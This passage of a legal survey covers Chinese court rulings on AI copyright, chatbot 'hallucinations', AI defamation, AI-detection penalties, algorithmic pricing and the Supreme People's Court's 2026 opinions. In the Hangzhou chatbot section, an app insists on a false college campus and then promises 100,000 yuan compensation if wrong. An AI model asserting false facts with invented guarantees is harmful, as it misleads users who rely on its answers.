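Hogan Lovells argues that it would be unreasonable to give a heavily involved user the copyright in a picture while making the platform bear most of the liability if the picture infringes. Neither Ultraman judgment divides responsibility among the model's developer, the platform and the user. SCLA did not sue all three, which would have made the court address that question.

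### A platform that took enough care

The next major dispute went better for the platform. A user trained two LoRA models on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The user published and sold the models on an AI platform, where others could use them to generate pictures of her. The series' rights holder sued both the user and the platform.

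On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District court in Shanghai held only the user liable. It ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). That is more than either AI company had paid over Ultraman.

The platform won because it had taken the kind of precautions that the earlier defendants had not. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it had warned users about infringement, set up complaint and review systems, removed the models promptly and updated its screening. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026. Cai and Qiu report that the appeal judges did not think the infringement was obvious, because it took considerable judgement to decide whether the generated pictures were substantially similar to Medusa.

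That last point helps platforms a great deal. Comparing two cartoon characters takes little expertise, and the Hangzhou court had thought infringement easy to recognise in Ultraman's case. However, the Hangzhou platform had displayed Ultraman on its homepage, where its staff were very likely to see him. If courts follow the Shanghai ruling, a platform without such a display may face little risk of liability until somebody complains.

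Tang Ruoyu, a Jinshan judge, stated the rule more broadly in November 2026. He said that the Civil Code's safe harbour applies to AI platforms, which owe no compensation if they act promptly after a notice, according to Shangguan News's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026). He was explaining the Medusa case, in which a user had made and published the add-on. His statement does not establish that a service like the one in Guangzhou, which draws a protected character for anyone who types the character's name, could also wait for a notice.

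### Is training itself an infringement?

The Copyright Law has no specific exception for AI training. Article 24 lists twelve uses that need no permission and adds any others provided for in laws or administrative regulations. Training a commercial model is not among them. Even a permitted use must not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

Cai and Qiu conclude that training without permission generally falls outside the exception. They also discuss a 2011 SPC policy document that allows courts, in special cases where innovation requires it, to weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. These resemble the factors in American fair use law. Lawyers disagree about whether the document lets judges go beyond the statutory list or only helps them apply it. The CAC requires training data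 to be lawful, but this does not settle whether training infringes copyright.

The Hangzhou court favoured a lenient standard for training and a stricter one for output. It said that training generally aims to learn patterns from earlier works, keeps those works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Training could therefore count as fair use unless there was evidence that the developer wanted to use the works' original expression, or that training had interfered with their normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner.

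CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment to find that training generative models is fair use. Ran and colleagues read it more narrowly, because SCLA had not shown that the platform trained its own base model on Ultraman, and because the court made the remark while explaining why it would not order a wider deletion. The narrower reading is more convincing, although the court's words were general. The court's reasoning also fits the add-ons badly, since users had trained them to reproduce Ultraman and the court ordered their removal. The appeal court expressly declined to comment on fair use because SCLA had not appealed on that point.

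In the Medusa case, the two Shanghai courts gave different reasons for holding the user liable. The Jinshan court found that the user had reproduced the character while collecting the pictures and while training, publishing and using the models. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, written for the law firm Han Kun before the appeal ruling, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) took this finding to mean that assembling a training set could itself be unauthorised copying.

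The appeal court started from the purpose of the reproduction right, which it described as control over making a work appear again. A LoRA model stores a statistical compression of what it learned and does not necessarily reproduce the pictures used to train it. In the court's view, training the model on pictures of Medusa infringed the reproduction right only once the model generated something substantially similar to her. The user still lost because the models had generated such pictures.

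This could protect a developer whose model never reproduces the works it learned from, without the need for a fair use defence. The legal status of the files collected before training is less clear. The Copyright Law includes digitisation in its definition of copying, and Ye, Zhao and Lu argue that keeping a library of works on a hard disk creates stable copies, even if loading them briefly into memory does not. The appeal court's account of a trained model does not explain why storing unlicensed pictures would be lawful.

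Some Chinese scholars would exclude training from copyright altogether, because the model uses the works as statistical samples and not for their expression. Judges have shown some sympathy for developers. Du Changhui, vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, said in 2025 that the law should favour access to data during pre-training and give more weight to owners' rights when a model generates and distributes content. Under recent national standards, which are stricter, developers should respect licence terms and not collect data that a website has marked as off limits.

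None of these judgments decided whether a developer may train a base model on other people's work when the output does not resemble that work. The SPC's September 2026 opinions address data training, but judges and academics were still debating it at a Shanghai High People's Court seminar the following month, according to People's Court Daily (2026).

Four illustrators have sued in the Beijing Internet Court, alleging that Trik AI, an image tool associated with Xiaohongshu, used their pictures as training material without permission. The court heard the case in June 2024, but no judgment seems to be public. Unlike SCLA, the illustrators object to the training itself. They also have to prove what went into the model, which may depend on whether the court orders the developer to produce its training records.

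## The Hangzhou chatbot case: liability for false AI statements

In July 2025 a man surnamed Liang sued the company behind a chatbot that had given him false information about a college and then offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, calls the lawsuit the first Chinese infringement case over a "hallucination", a false statement that a generative model presents as fact.

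The defendant, identified in published accounts only as a technology company, ran a general-purpose app for writing text and looking up information, built on its own language model. Song and Wu (2026) report in People's Court Daily that Liang accepted the user agreement and registered in March 2025. On 29 June he asked about applying to a college, and the app gave him inaccurate information about one of the college's campuses. When he objected, the app still responded that the campus existed. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* translates the app's subsequent statement as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan."

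Liang then gave the app admissions information from the college's website. The app's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there on 25 July but asked for only 9,999 yuan.

The court ruled in December 2025, according to two lawyers at the firm KWM in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, which cannot be right because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. The court had not published the full text by February 2026.

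### Why the promise did not bind the company

Under Chinese civil law, a promise binds a company only if it is the company's "declaration of intent", an outward expression of its will to be bound. The court held that an AI model has no legal personality, so it could not make such a declaration itself or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model as a tool to make its own offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the app generated. The judges also thought social expectations and commercial practice did not yet make it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.

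Only the point about legal personality applies to every AI system; the rest of the ruling depends on the facts. A shop that set up a chatbot to offer refunds would be in a weaker position than this company because it would be using the software to convey its own terms. Courts abroad have held businesses responsible for what their chatbots told customers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by a German appeal court in Hamm, which held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's false statements and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. A Canadian decision in 2024 reached a similar result. Those businesses had put chatbots on their own websites to serve their own customers, while Liang had asked a general-purpose app about a college that the app's company did not run.

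### A service, not a product

The court classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang's claim fell under fault liability. If the chatbot had counted as a product, the company would have faced strict liability, and Liang would have had to prove only a defect, harm and a causal link. The SPC's September 2026 opinions later adopted fault liability as the default rule for AI disputes nationally.

The judges started from the CAC's generative AI rules, which call such apps "services", and gave four reasons:

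- A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection.
- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate.
- Liability without fault might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The wording of the CAC's rules is weak support, because the regulator was defining which companies it supervises and had no reason to consider how private parties should share losses. The argument about control is better, since nobody can test a chatbot's every possible answer the way a manufacturer can test a kettle before selling it. Even so, product liability normally applies whether or not the manufacturer could have prevented the defect, so a lack of control does not obviously favour the provider. The last reason is industrial policy,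 which the court openly acknowledged. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, argues that strict liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation.

The classification probably made no difference to the result, because Liang had no evidence of any loss and would have lost under product liability as well. A claimant with a serious injury would give a court more reason to reconsider the classification. Lawyers interviewed for a Xinhua report in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) also noted that Liang had used a general app rather than a robot running AI software or a specialised tool from which users expect greater accuracy.

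### The three duties

Liang said that the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply and had led him to spend money on checking the facts and suing. The court regarded these as purely financial losses. Because he did not claim damage to an established right, such as his reputation or property, the judges would not infer wrongdoing from the harm alone. They asked instead whether the company had breached any of three duties of care.

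| Duty | What the court expected | How the company fared |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | Strict review of harmful or illegal material | A wrong campus is not prohibited content |
| Warnings | Conspicuous notice that answers may be wrong, plus a specific warning when a question involves personal safety or property | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
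| Accuracy | The technical measures that are standard in the industry | Retrieval-augmented generation, several layers of safeguards, and completed security assessments and filings |

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

Cheng explains that a provider is at fault if its model produces unlawful content, but that it meets its duty on accuracy by using reasonable methods, even if an answer is wrong. According to CTILS, the court would demand more from services in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

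The accuracy standard is weak when every leading app makes the same kind of mistake, because a claimant then cannot prove fault by showing that the defendant's app makes it too. The court described the duty of care as adjustable, and the standard should rise as the industry's methods improve, but the companies largely determine how fast that happens.

The finding that the warnings were adequate is also open to question. A notice in the interface said that the content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully. The app then contradicted this notice by generating an assurance that its answer was right and an offer of money if it was wrong. None of the published accounts explains why the general notice was still enough. However, Liang soon found the correct information himself, and the court held that the false answer had not materially affected his application. That holding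 would have defeated the claim even if the warnings had been inadequate.

### A script about a dead livestreaming host

In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in March 2026, the user had published a false AI answer, whereas Liang kept his to himself until he sued. A livestreaming agency sued over a video about one of its hosts, who had died. According to the Beijing Internet Court (2026), the video alleged that the host had hidden antidepressants by calling them throat lozenges, and that a doctor had ordered rest while the host's "team" pressed for more broadcasts. The agency asked for an apology and 30,000 yuan.

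The user produced a screen recording to support the claim that AI had written the script. The recording showed a request for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage people to look after their health. The user then told the AI tool to add material from online reports. The tool searched several platforms and revised the text, which the user recorded and posted unchanged.

This was evidence of where the words had come from, but not that they were true. The court held that someone who uses generative AI to make and publish a video must make the necessary checks. The user had not named the sources or checked their reliability, and could not prove the claims about 15-hour days or the doctor's advice. Viewers would understand the "team" to be the agency, and several had criticised it in the comments. The court ordered the user to post an apology on their account and pay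 compensation, but did not publish the amount. The judgment has taken effect.

It is less clear how much the missing AI label mattered. China Daily reported it as a breach of the user's duty to declare AI-generated content, but the court's own account does not mention a label.

A Guangzhou case links the label to fault more clearly. In August 2025 the operator of a finance account gave an AI app a 1,700-character document about the alleged crimes of a listed company's executive and asked for an article of at least 10,000 characters. After seven rounds of prompts, the app produced more than 15,000 characters, including claims that the company had inflated its profits. People read the published article about 11,000 times. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that the Guangzhou Internet Court found the operator had supplied false source material, used leading prompts, checked nothing and left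 out the label. Together these amounted to a lack of reasonable care, and the court ordered an apology and damages.

Another court took the same view of publication in a suit by the actress Yang Mi. A man had used AI to generate false claims about her and posted them without checking. As quoted by Mammoth News (2026), the judgment says the publisher has a "basic duty" to check whether the content is true.

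### Should users have to check?

These rulings leave much of the checking to the person who publishes. The main argument for this is that the user controls whether a false answer leaves a private chat, where it may do little damage. The user also knows what the text is for and can concentrate on the few claims that could hurt somebody. Developers face an enormous number of unpredictable questions, and the Hangzhou court thought it technically unrealistic to expect them to review every answer for accuracy. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, agrees that developers cannot answer for everything their models generate, but says they must still warn users and meet their other duties.

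Users, however, cannot inspect the model. They do not know what data it was trained on, how often its output contains made-up facts, or why that output relies on one source rather than another. The user in the Beijing case had at least asked for published reports, and may have thought the revised script summarized them. Each user can check only one text at a time, but developers can measure such errors across many conversations and correct them for everyone.

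This objection helps the defendants in these cases very little. They could have opened the reports the model cited without understanding how it worked, and they could have left out what a doctor had told someone who later died if they could not confirm it. The objection is stronger when a user acts on an answer privately, especially in medicine, where checking may require knowledge the user lacks. A user's duty to check does not protect the subject of a false statement that the provider itself shows to the public.

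### Li Xiaoliang v. Baidu

A Nanjing court has held a provider liable in that situation. Li Xiaoliang, a practising lawyer, found in September 2024 that Baidu's search engine was suggesting queries about his supposed conviction. On 30 September, a search for the length of his sentence returned an AI answer saying he had received three years for causing an explosion. The answer appeared beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe and linked to a criminal judgment against someone with the same name.

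Li had already sent Baidu's legal department a letter about the false information and complained through several other channels. He sued to have the information deleted and asked for an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost income, and damages for emotional harm. Baidu replied that the model had failed to tell two people apart, that it could not have foreseen this, and that the law should protect neutral technology. It also blamed the wording of the search, but Li said he had clicked on Baidu's own suggestions.

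The Jiangbei New Area court found that Baidu had damaged Li's reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. The judges found Baidu at fault because it had used AI to combine the text and the photograph into an answer that plainly pointed to Li. They did not hold it liable for the search suggestions. They ordered only a written apology because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps, according to Legal Daily (2026).

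The ruling is compatible with Liang's defeat. Li was defending his established right to reputation and had suffered a concrete injury. A notice telling users to check the answer also does little to protect him, since he was not the one relying on the answer. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues that Baidu could not use the safe harbour for hosts because it had generated new false content. Xu also argues that a criminal accusation is the sort of high-risk statement a provider can guard against in advance.

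MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) says the court did not impose strict liability. As reported, however, its reasoning comes fairly close, because the court inferred that Baidu was at fault from the fact that its system had created the false answer, without naming a precaution that would have prevented it. Li's complaints would have been a firmer basis for finding fault, because under the SPC's guidance of September 2026, a provider can be liable if it fails to act in time after someone notifies it of infringing output, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports.

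Foreign courts have also divided over such claims. In the United States, Walters lost a defamation suit against OpenAI in 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) discusses the court's treatment of disclaimers and reasonable reliance. By contrast, in a preliminary ruling on facts closer to Li's, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and ordered it to stop spreading the claims, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

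Baidu did not apologise within the ten days the court had allowed, so Li had to apply for enforcement. He had received the apology by 22 September 2026, when Red Star News (2026) reported that Baidu had applied for a retrial. No court had yet decided whether to grant one. A private letter does not reach the people who saw the false answer. Xu Wei (2025), a legal scholar in Shanghai, argues that providers should send those users a correction, but should generally pay low damages because their fault is negligence and few people usually see any one answer. Baidu's AI assistant, meanwhile, had stopped answering questions about Li. When a reporter asked who he was, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, although it still answered questions about other lawyers.

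## Tang v. a content platform, and the pricing cases: challenges to platform algorithms

Tang answered a question on an online platform with a little over 200 characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's detection tool classified the answer as AI-generated. Because Tang had not labelled it as AI content, the platform hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI and complained to the platform, without success. Tang then sued for breach of contract in the Beijing Internet Court, asking it to cancel the penalties and have the violation deleted from the platform's records.

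### Who had to prove what

The court accepted that the platform could check Tang's answer and penalise a violation of its labelling rule. According to the Beijing court's 2025 collection, the platform had posted a notice telling users to label AI-generated content and warning that it would restrict the circulation of anything unlabelled. The judges treated this notice as part of the service agreement. They also said that good faith requires users to label AI content honestly. The dispute was about whether an AI had written Tang's answer.

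The court said that a user should ordinarily produce some initial evidence of human authorship, such as a draft, an original, a source file or source data. Courts have wanted similar records from people claiming copyright in AI-assisted pictures. But someone who types a short answer straight into a text box has no draft to show, so the judges thought it neither reasonable nor realistic to demand one from Tang.

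The platform controlled the detector and decided what the result meant, so the court expected it to justify its decision with proof or a reasonable explanation. The platform offered neither, and the court held that it had penalised the account without a factual basis and had therefore broken the contract.

The judges did not find that Tang had written the answer, so a user who had secretly used AI to write 200 characters could also win if the platform could not explain its result. This is a drawback of the ruling, but a small one when the penalty is a hidden post and a day's suspension. A student accused of submitting a machine-written thesis would be in a different position, since writing a thesis normally produces drafts and notes.

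### The algorithm filing and the human review

The platform gave the court details of its algorithm filing with the CAC, but the judges could not see how the filing was relevant to the dispute. According to a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, the recommendation algorithm rules require providers to file their name, the form of service, the field in which they use the algorithm, the algorithm's type, a self-assessment report and the information they intend to publish. These details would not explain why a tool had flagged a particular answer, and a properly registered detector can still produce a wrong result.

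The platform's reviewers had also checked the answer by hand for very obvious signs of human emotion, a standard the court found unscientific and unconvincing. Much human writing lacks such signs, especially practical advice about driving lessons, and a language model can produce emotional text on request. The review therefore gave the court no independent reason to trust the detector's result.

The court ordered the platform to make the answer visible again and delete the violation from its records. By then, the suspension had long expired. The platform appealed but later withdrew its appeal, so the judgment took effect without a higher court's review.

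### How much explanation is enough

The court asked the platform for a "moderate" explanation of the decision's basis and result. It did not require the platform to publish its code, which probably would not have helped anyone. Similarly, according to the commentary translated by CSIS, people without specialist knowledge would struggle to understand how algorithms in general work even if their operating principles were public.

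More useful evidence would be the detector's error rate on short human texts, the score it gave Tang's answer and the score at which the platform acts. Even when the error rate is low, a large share of flagged posts can be human-written. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are unlabelled AI text, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of human posts. It would flag 45 AI posts and 19 human ones, so about 30% of the flagged users would have written their own posts. The platform could truthfully say that its tool correctly classified 98% of human posts, but it would need more evidence to justify penalising one user.

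The platform could also choose a milder response. Under the CAC's labelling measures, a platform that detects traces of AI generation in a post not declared as AI-generated can mark it as suspected AI content. A mistaken label would still annoy the author, but readers could see the post and the platform would not have to treat the author as a rule-breaker.

Tang's claim relied on the contract, not on a general right to an explanation. Article 24 of the PIPL gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses their personal data to make an automated decision with a major effect on their interests, and a right to refuse such a decision if it is made solely by automated means. A one-day suspension may not count as a major effect, and it is unclear whether checking the style of a text counts as an automated decision about a person. The contract claim avoided both problems, so it may be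 the more practical way to challenge the many small penalties that platforms impose.

A platform might try to avoid the ruling by stating in its terms that the detector's result is final. The user could then rely on Articles 496 and 497 of the Civil Code, which govern standard terms. According to the CSIS commentary, a platform must draw attention to restrictive terms that users would not reasonably expect, and cannot use standard terms to take away users' main rights.

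### A hotel room at twice the price

Tang knew what the platform had decided and roughly why, because the platform had sent a notice of the violation, but customers who suspect that an algorithm raised a price usually see only the price.

In July 2020 a customer surnamed Hu paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room through Ctrip, the travel service owned by Trip.com. Hu was a "Diamond VIP" member, and the hotel's own price for the room was 1,377.63 yuan, according to the blog post *China's privay landscape*. Hu sued, alleging what Chinese consumers call "big data swindling", in which a platform uses what it knows about loyal customers to charge them more.

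The Keqiao District court in Shaoxing ruled for Hu in July 2021. Qu, in *Trip.com ordered to make exception to privacy policy in lawsuit*, reported that the court found price discrimination. The Shaoxing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision in January 2022. Caixin's *Trip.com Loses Lawsuit Over Undisclosed Third-Party Bookings* (2022) instead reports that Trip.com lost on grounds of fraud, because it had not told Hu that a third-party agent was selling the room, and that the court criticised the company for allowing price gouging on its platform.

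Caixin reports an award of 6,045.48 yuan, exactly four times the 1,511.37 yuan difference between the two prices. This is consistent with a refund of the overcharge plus triple compensation for fraud.

Fraud was much easier to prove than discrimination. Hu had to show that Ctrip had hidden who was selling the room, and the booking records were enough to prove it. The Beijing Internet Court has publicised a hotel-booking case with a similar rule, which makes platforms liable if they do not clearly identify the merchants they host. Neither rule depends on how an algorithm sets prices.

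The two prices in Hu's case are also weak evidence of discrimination, because one came from an agent on Ctrip and the other from the hotel. An agent who doubles the price for everybody is overcharging but not discriminating. Hu would have needed to know what Ctrip was offering other people for the same room at the same time to show that loyal customers paid more. The OECD's international database of AI incidents nevertheless lists the case as discrimination, under the title *Ctrip Penalized for AI-Driven Price Discrimination Against Loyal Customer* (2021).

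In a separate order on personal data, the Keqiao court told Trip.com either to let Hu use the service without accepting its privacy policy and service agreement, or to stop collecting unnecessary information about Hu. The PIPL was still a draft at the time, but the order was close to its later rule that companies may collect only the data they need. Like the deletion order in Guo Bing's zoo case, this one applied to a single customer, although Qu thought it could encourage further suits that might force a change for all users. It is unclear whether the order survived the appeal.

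### Three phone numbers and 48 test bookings

A ride-hailing customer surnamed Li tried to prove discrimination directly. Li had three accounts on the same platform, each with a different phone number but all verified under Li's name. When Li requested the same journey on each account, the prices, waiting times and recommended services differed. Li ran 48 simulated bookings over one route and had a notary record them all.

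Li sued under the Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids a dominant company from treating customers in the same position differently without a good reason. Li's lawyers, who describe the case in the Beijing municipal collection of technology cases, argued that the platform dominated the national ride-hailing market and that its algorithm discriminated between accounts the platform knew belonged to one person. The platform said the account with the lowest price had received a first-ride coupon for new users, and its records confirmed this. It also denied being dominant, saying it competed in Beijing with taxis, public transport and other apps.

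The first court dismissed the claim because Li had not proved that the conduct excluded or restricted competition. The appeal court assumed for the sake of argument that the platform was dominant and held that Li would still lose.

| What Li found | The appeal court's answer |
|---|---|
| Clearly lower prices on one account | A reasonable discount on a new user's first purchase is justified under the SPC's interpretation on antitrust suits |
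| Shorter waits on another | Small differences were within the normal variation of traffic |
| Different services recommended | Li could still choose any of them |

The court's reasoning on price is sensible but incomplete. Shops have long offered discounts to attract new customers, and everyone can use the first-ride coupon once. But the platform knew that Li was not a new customer. Because it counted rides by account instead of by person, an existing customer could qualify for the coupon by registering another number, while one who kept the same number paid full price. Li's lawyers also worry that a platform could use new-user discounts to hide persistently higher prices for regular customers. The appeal court did not have to decide that point because the coupon explained the price gap in Li's test.

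A better-designed test might have made the case harder to dismiss. If all three accounts had already taken a ride, the coupon could not have explained the difference. Li could then have compared a frequent user with an occasional one, sending the requests at the same moment from the same place and swapping the phones between rounds. The lawyers' description gives no figures for the price gaps or waiting times, so it is hard to judge how much of the variation could be due to traffic.

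Although Li lost, the lawsuit made the platform disclose its discount rules, and the appeal court warned the platform to respect consumers' rights. The judges also told Li that the consumer protection and e-commerce statutes might offer another remedy.

### Why discrimination is hard to prove from outside

Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, a customer in Li's position has to do four things before the platform needs to justify itself:

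1. Define the relevant market, for example ride-hailing across China or all transport in Beijing.
2. Show that the platform dominates it.
3. Show that the platform treated customers in the same position differently.
4. Show harm to competition, at least on the first court's approach.

The first two steps require economic evidence that individuals rarely have. For example, a ride-hailing company's market share is much smaller if the market includes buses and the underground. The fourth step is poorly suited to consumer complaints, because a platform can overcharge its loyal customers without harming any rival.

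Other statutes avoid some of these steps. Article 24 of the PIPL bars companies, dominant or not, from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. The PIPL also presumes fault, but the customer would still have to prove the unequal treatment, so the third step is a problem under any statute.

Prices for rides and hotel rooms change from minute to minute. Two quotes can differ because of demand, a coupon, the time of the request or the customer's history, and a screenshot does not show which of these caused the difference. The customer sees only a few quotes, while the platform's logs contain all of them and the data used to set each one.

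Requesting personal data under the PIPL may not help users much in challenging an algorithm. On 1 November 2021, the day the law took effect, a user asked a video app for a complete viewing history in a spreadsheet. The company replied that it had no such function. It sent part of the history 107 days later, the day before the first court hearing, with links in place of the videos' titles and creators. The first court accepted this as "timely" because the law set no deadline, and ordered the company to provide only about two months of further records. The appeal court upheld that order but criticised the company for its mechanical replies and long delay, and made it pay the 300 yuan court fee. Even a prompt and complete answer would have listed only the videos the app had shown, without explaining how its algorithm chose them. A customer making a similar request to a ride-hailing company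 could obtain their own quotes but not anybody else's.

Li's lawyers suggest shifting the burden of proof, so that a platform would have to prove its decision was fair once a customer has initial evidence of clearly unfair treatment by an algorithm. The Beijing court did something similar for Tang, also because only the company can see how its system reached the result. But Tang's platform had accused its user of breaking a rule, so it was natural to ask the platform for evidence, whereas in a pricing case the customer makes the accusation. If any two different quotes were enough to shift the burden, a company might have to open its pricing system to every dissatisfied passenger and competitor. A fairer threshold would be a series of controlled tests that ruled out coupons and timing, which a customer could run with a few phones.

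Newer rules make the prohibition clearer, but none gives customers access to the platform's logs. Pricing rules issued in late 2025 ban platforms from basing prices on a consumer's willingness or ability to pay without the consumer's knowledge, according to Jiemian's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*. Several agencies announced further measures on 7 January 2026, which Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) calls the clearest attempt yet to separate discrimination from lawful promotions. The SPC's September 2026 opinions added a national rule for the courts.

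Regulators can demand records that are unavailable to customers. In 2026 the national market regulator ruled against Trip.com over the terms it imposed on hotels. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the regulator rejected Trip.com's argument that its arrangements benefited consumers and found that they distorted competition with rival platforms. But the decision protected hotels' freedom to set prices and did not address whether Trip.com charged different travellers different amounts.

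### When a platform recommends infringing videos

Claimants have done better when they could see what an algorithm had done. iQIYI, a video streaming company, held the exclusive online rights to the hit costume drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. While the series was running, users of ByteDance's news app Toutiao uploaded short clips of it, which the app recommended to other users. iQIYI sued ByteDance for 30 million yuan in Beijing's Haidian District court (Dai and Yang, *China's iQiyi seeks US$4.4 million in damages for unlicensed streaming*). Sun and Qiu's *iQiyi v Douyin* calls it China's first infringement case about a short-video platform's recommendation algorithm.

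ByteDance said it had only provided storage for its users' uploads and had taken reasonable care. iQIYI had sent warning letters without links to the clips, so ByteDance could argue that it did not know which ones to remove and that the safe harbour still protected it.

The court found ByteDance liable for helping its users infringe. It held that a company that both stores and recommends videos owes a higher duty of care, since recommendation spreads infringing clips further and brings the platform more traffic. ByteDance should have known about the infringement even without links to the clips, because the drama was so popular, the clips attracted so many views and comments, and its algorithm was recommending them.

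The commentary translated by CSIS distinguishes the finding that the platform "should have known" of the infringement from a presumption that it actually knew. "Should have known" means the platform had a duty to find out and failed to, which is negligence. Article 1197 of the Civil Code now makes a platform jointly liable with its user if the platform knew or should have known of the user's infringement and did not take necessary measures.

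ByteDance had taken some measures, but the court judged them by their results. Large numbers of infringing clips kept appearing after the date ByteDance said it had introduced copyright controls, and the company was slow to deal with them. ByteDance could not excuse itself by saying that its recommendation system did not identify what was in a video. The court said the company could still have limited which videos were eligible for recommendation, adjusted how the system chose among them, and checked clips again once they began to spread. Checking clips as they spread is the most practical of these measures, because staff cannot watch every upload but can review the few that reach a mass audience.

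The court awarded iQIYI 1.5 million yuan for its losses and 500,000 for its legal costs, together a fifteenth of what it had claimed. iQIYI also sued ByteDance's short-video app Douyin in several courts, without pursuing the many individual uploaders. Sun and Qiu put the total damages from the lawsuits at more than 10 million yuan. The two companies ended their dispute in July 2022 with a cooperation agreement.

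*Study on Copyright Infringement Liability of Short Video Platforms* describes the iQIYI ruling as going beyond the old notice-and-delete rule. It does, but how widely it applies depends heavily on the drama's fame. Nearly every large platform recommends content, so hardly any would keep the safe harbour if recommendation alone were enough to lose it. An independent film-maker with a small audience could not as easily argue that ByteDance should have recognised the clips. The ruling also treats the platform more favourably than a court treated the developer of the AI companion app, which was held to be a provider of the content itself partly because of its recommendations.

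A higher duty of care encourages platforms to block more, including material that users may lawfully post. Some clips retold the plot of *Story of Yanxi Palace* so fully that viewers did not need to pay for the series, while others showed only part of the picture and may have been fair use. The CSIS commentary notes that automated filters cannot reliably tell these apart, and that blocking harmless clips can also hurt the copyright owner by reducing interest in the show.

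If a copyright filter removed a lawful clip, the user could try Tang's argument and ask the platform to explain its decision. The platform would find this easier than the one in Tang's case did, because it can usually show the original footage that the filter matched. A person would still have to decide whether the clip was fair use, and checking only the match would not settle that.

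## The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions on AI disputes

By the summer of 2026, lower courts had ruled on cloned voices, chatbots and algorithmic prices, but judges had no national document to help them choose between those courts' approaches. On 7 September the SPC published the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (2026), which took effect the same day. The document has 24 articles in five parts: general principles, liability for harm, intellectual property, procedure and crime, and the courts' own working methods.

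### How the SPC drafted the document

The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) reports that the court's Research Office led the work, with a major contribution from the intellectual property division. MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* describes how Li Jian, the head of that division, promoted a cautious approach during the drafting. The SPC announced the project at a press conference in April, according to *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026).

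The drafters read the questions judges had sent to the SPC's online answer service, the rulings in its case database, and foreign law. They then consulted local courts, industry representatives, selected scholars and government departments, but not the general public. AI companies could therefore comment through their representatives, while people whose faces or voices had been copied had no similar way to comment.

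The SPC's adjudication committee reviewed the draft line by line and asked for changes, according to People's Court Daily (2026). The drafters added protection for the dead, an article on crime, and a duty for courts to guide the parties in producing evidence.

According to Susan Finder, who writes Supreme People's Court Monitor, the SPC chose to issue opinions because it intends judicial interpretations to last for a long time and so usually drafts them slowly. The drawback is that someone whose voice has been cloned has no binding interpretation to rely on, unlike the Tianjin resident who objected to face scans.

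Finder also surmises that the SPC timed the release for Xi Jinping's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. No official commentary gave that reason. Drafting began in 2025, so the visit could explain the release date but probably not why the SPC wrote the opinions.

### What the judges took from earlier cases

Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily (2026), describes the opinions as adapting existing law to new settings. Several of their rules also match earlier lower court decisions.

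| Subject | Rule in the opinions | Closest earlier ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of liability | Fault, unless a statute provides otherwise | Hangzhou chatbot case: same standard |
| Cloned faces and voices | A recognisable copy made and used without consent infringes the person's rights | Yin: same features for comparing voices |
| Digital copies of the dead | Close relatives can sue | None among the leading cases |
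| Harmful AI output | The provider is liable if it does not act promptly after a notice | Li v. Baidu: liability, on broader grounds |
| Training on public personal data | Generally allowed within a reasonable scope, unless the person has refused | Liao: consent required, but for a face-swapping template |
| Algorithmic pricing | A business is liable for harm from unreasonable differences | Ride-hailing case: claim failed under antitrust law |
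| Driver assistance | A victim can sue the driver and the maker or seller together | None among the leading cases |

### Faces, voices and the dead

Article 4 lists timbre, intonation and pronunciation style, the three features the Beijing Internet Court used to compare Yin's voice with its clone. Xinhua presents that judgment as a forerunner of the new rule. But Article 4 does not specify who must be able to recognize the voice, so the Beijing and Chengdu courts could keep their different tests.

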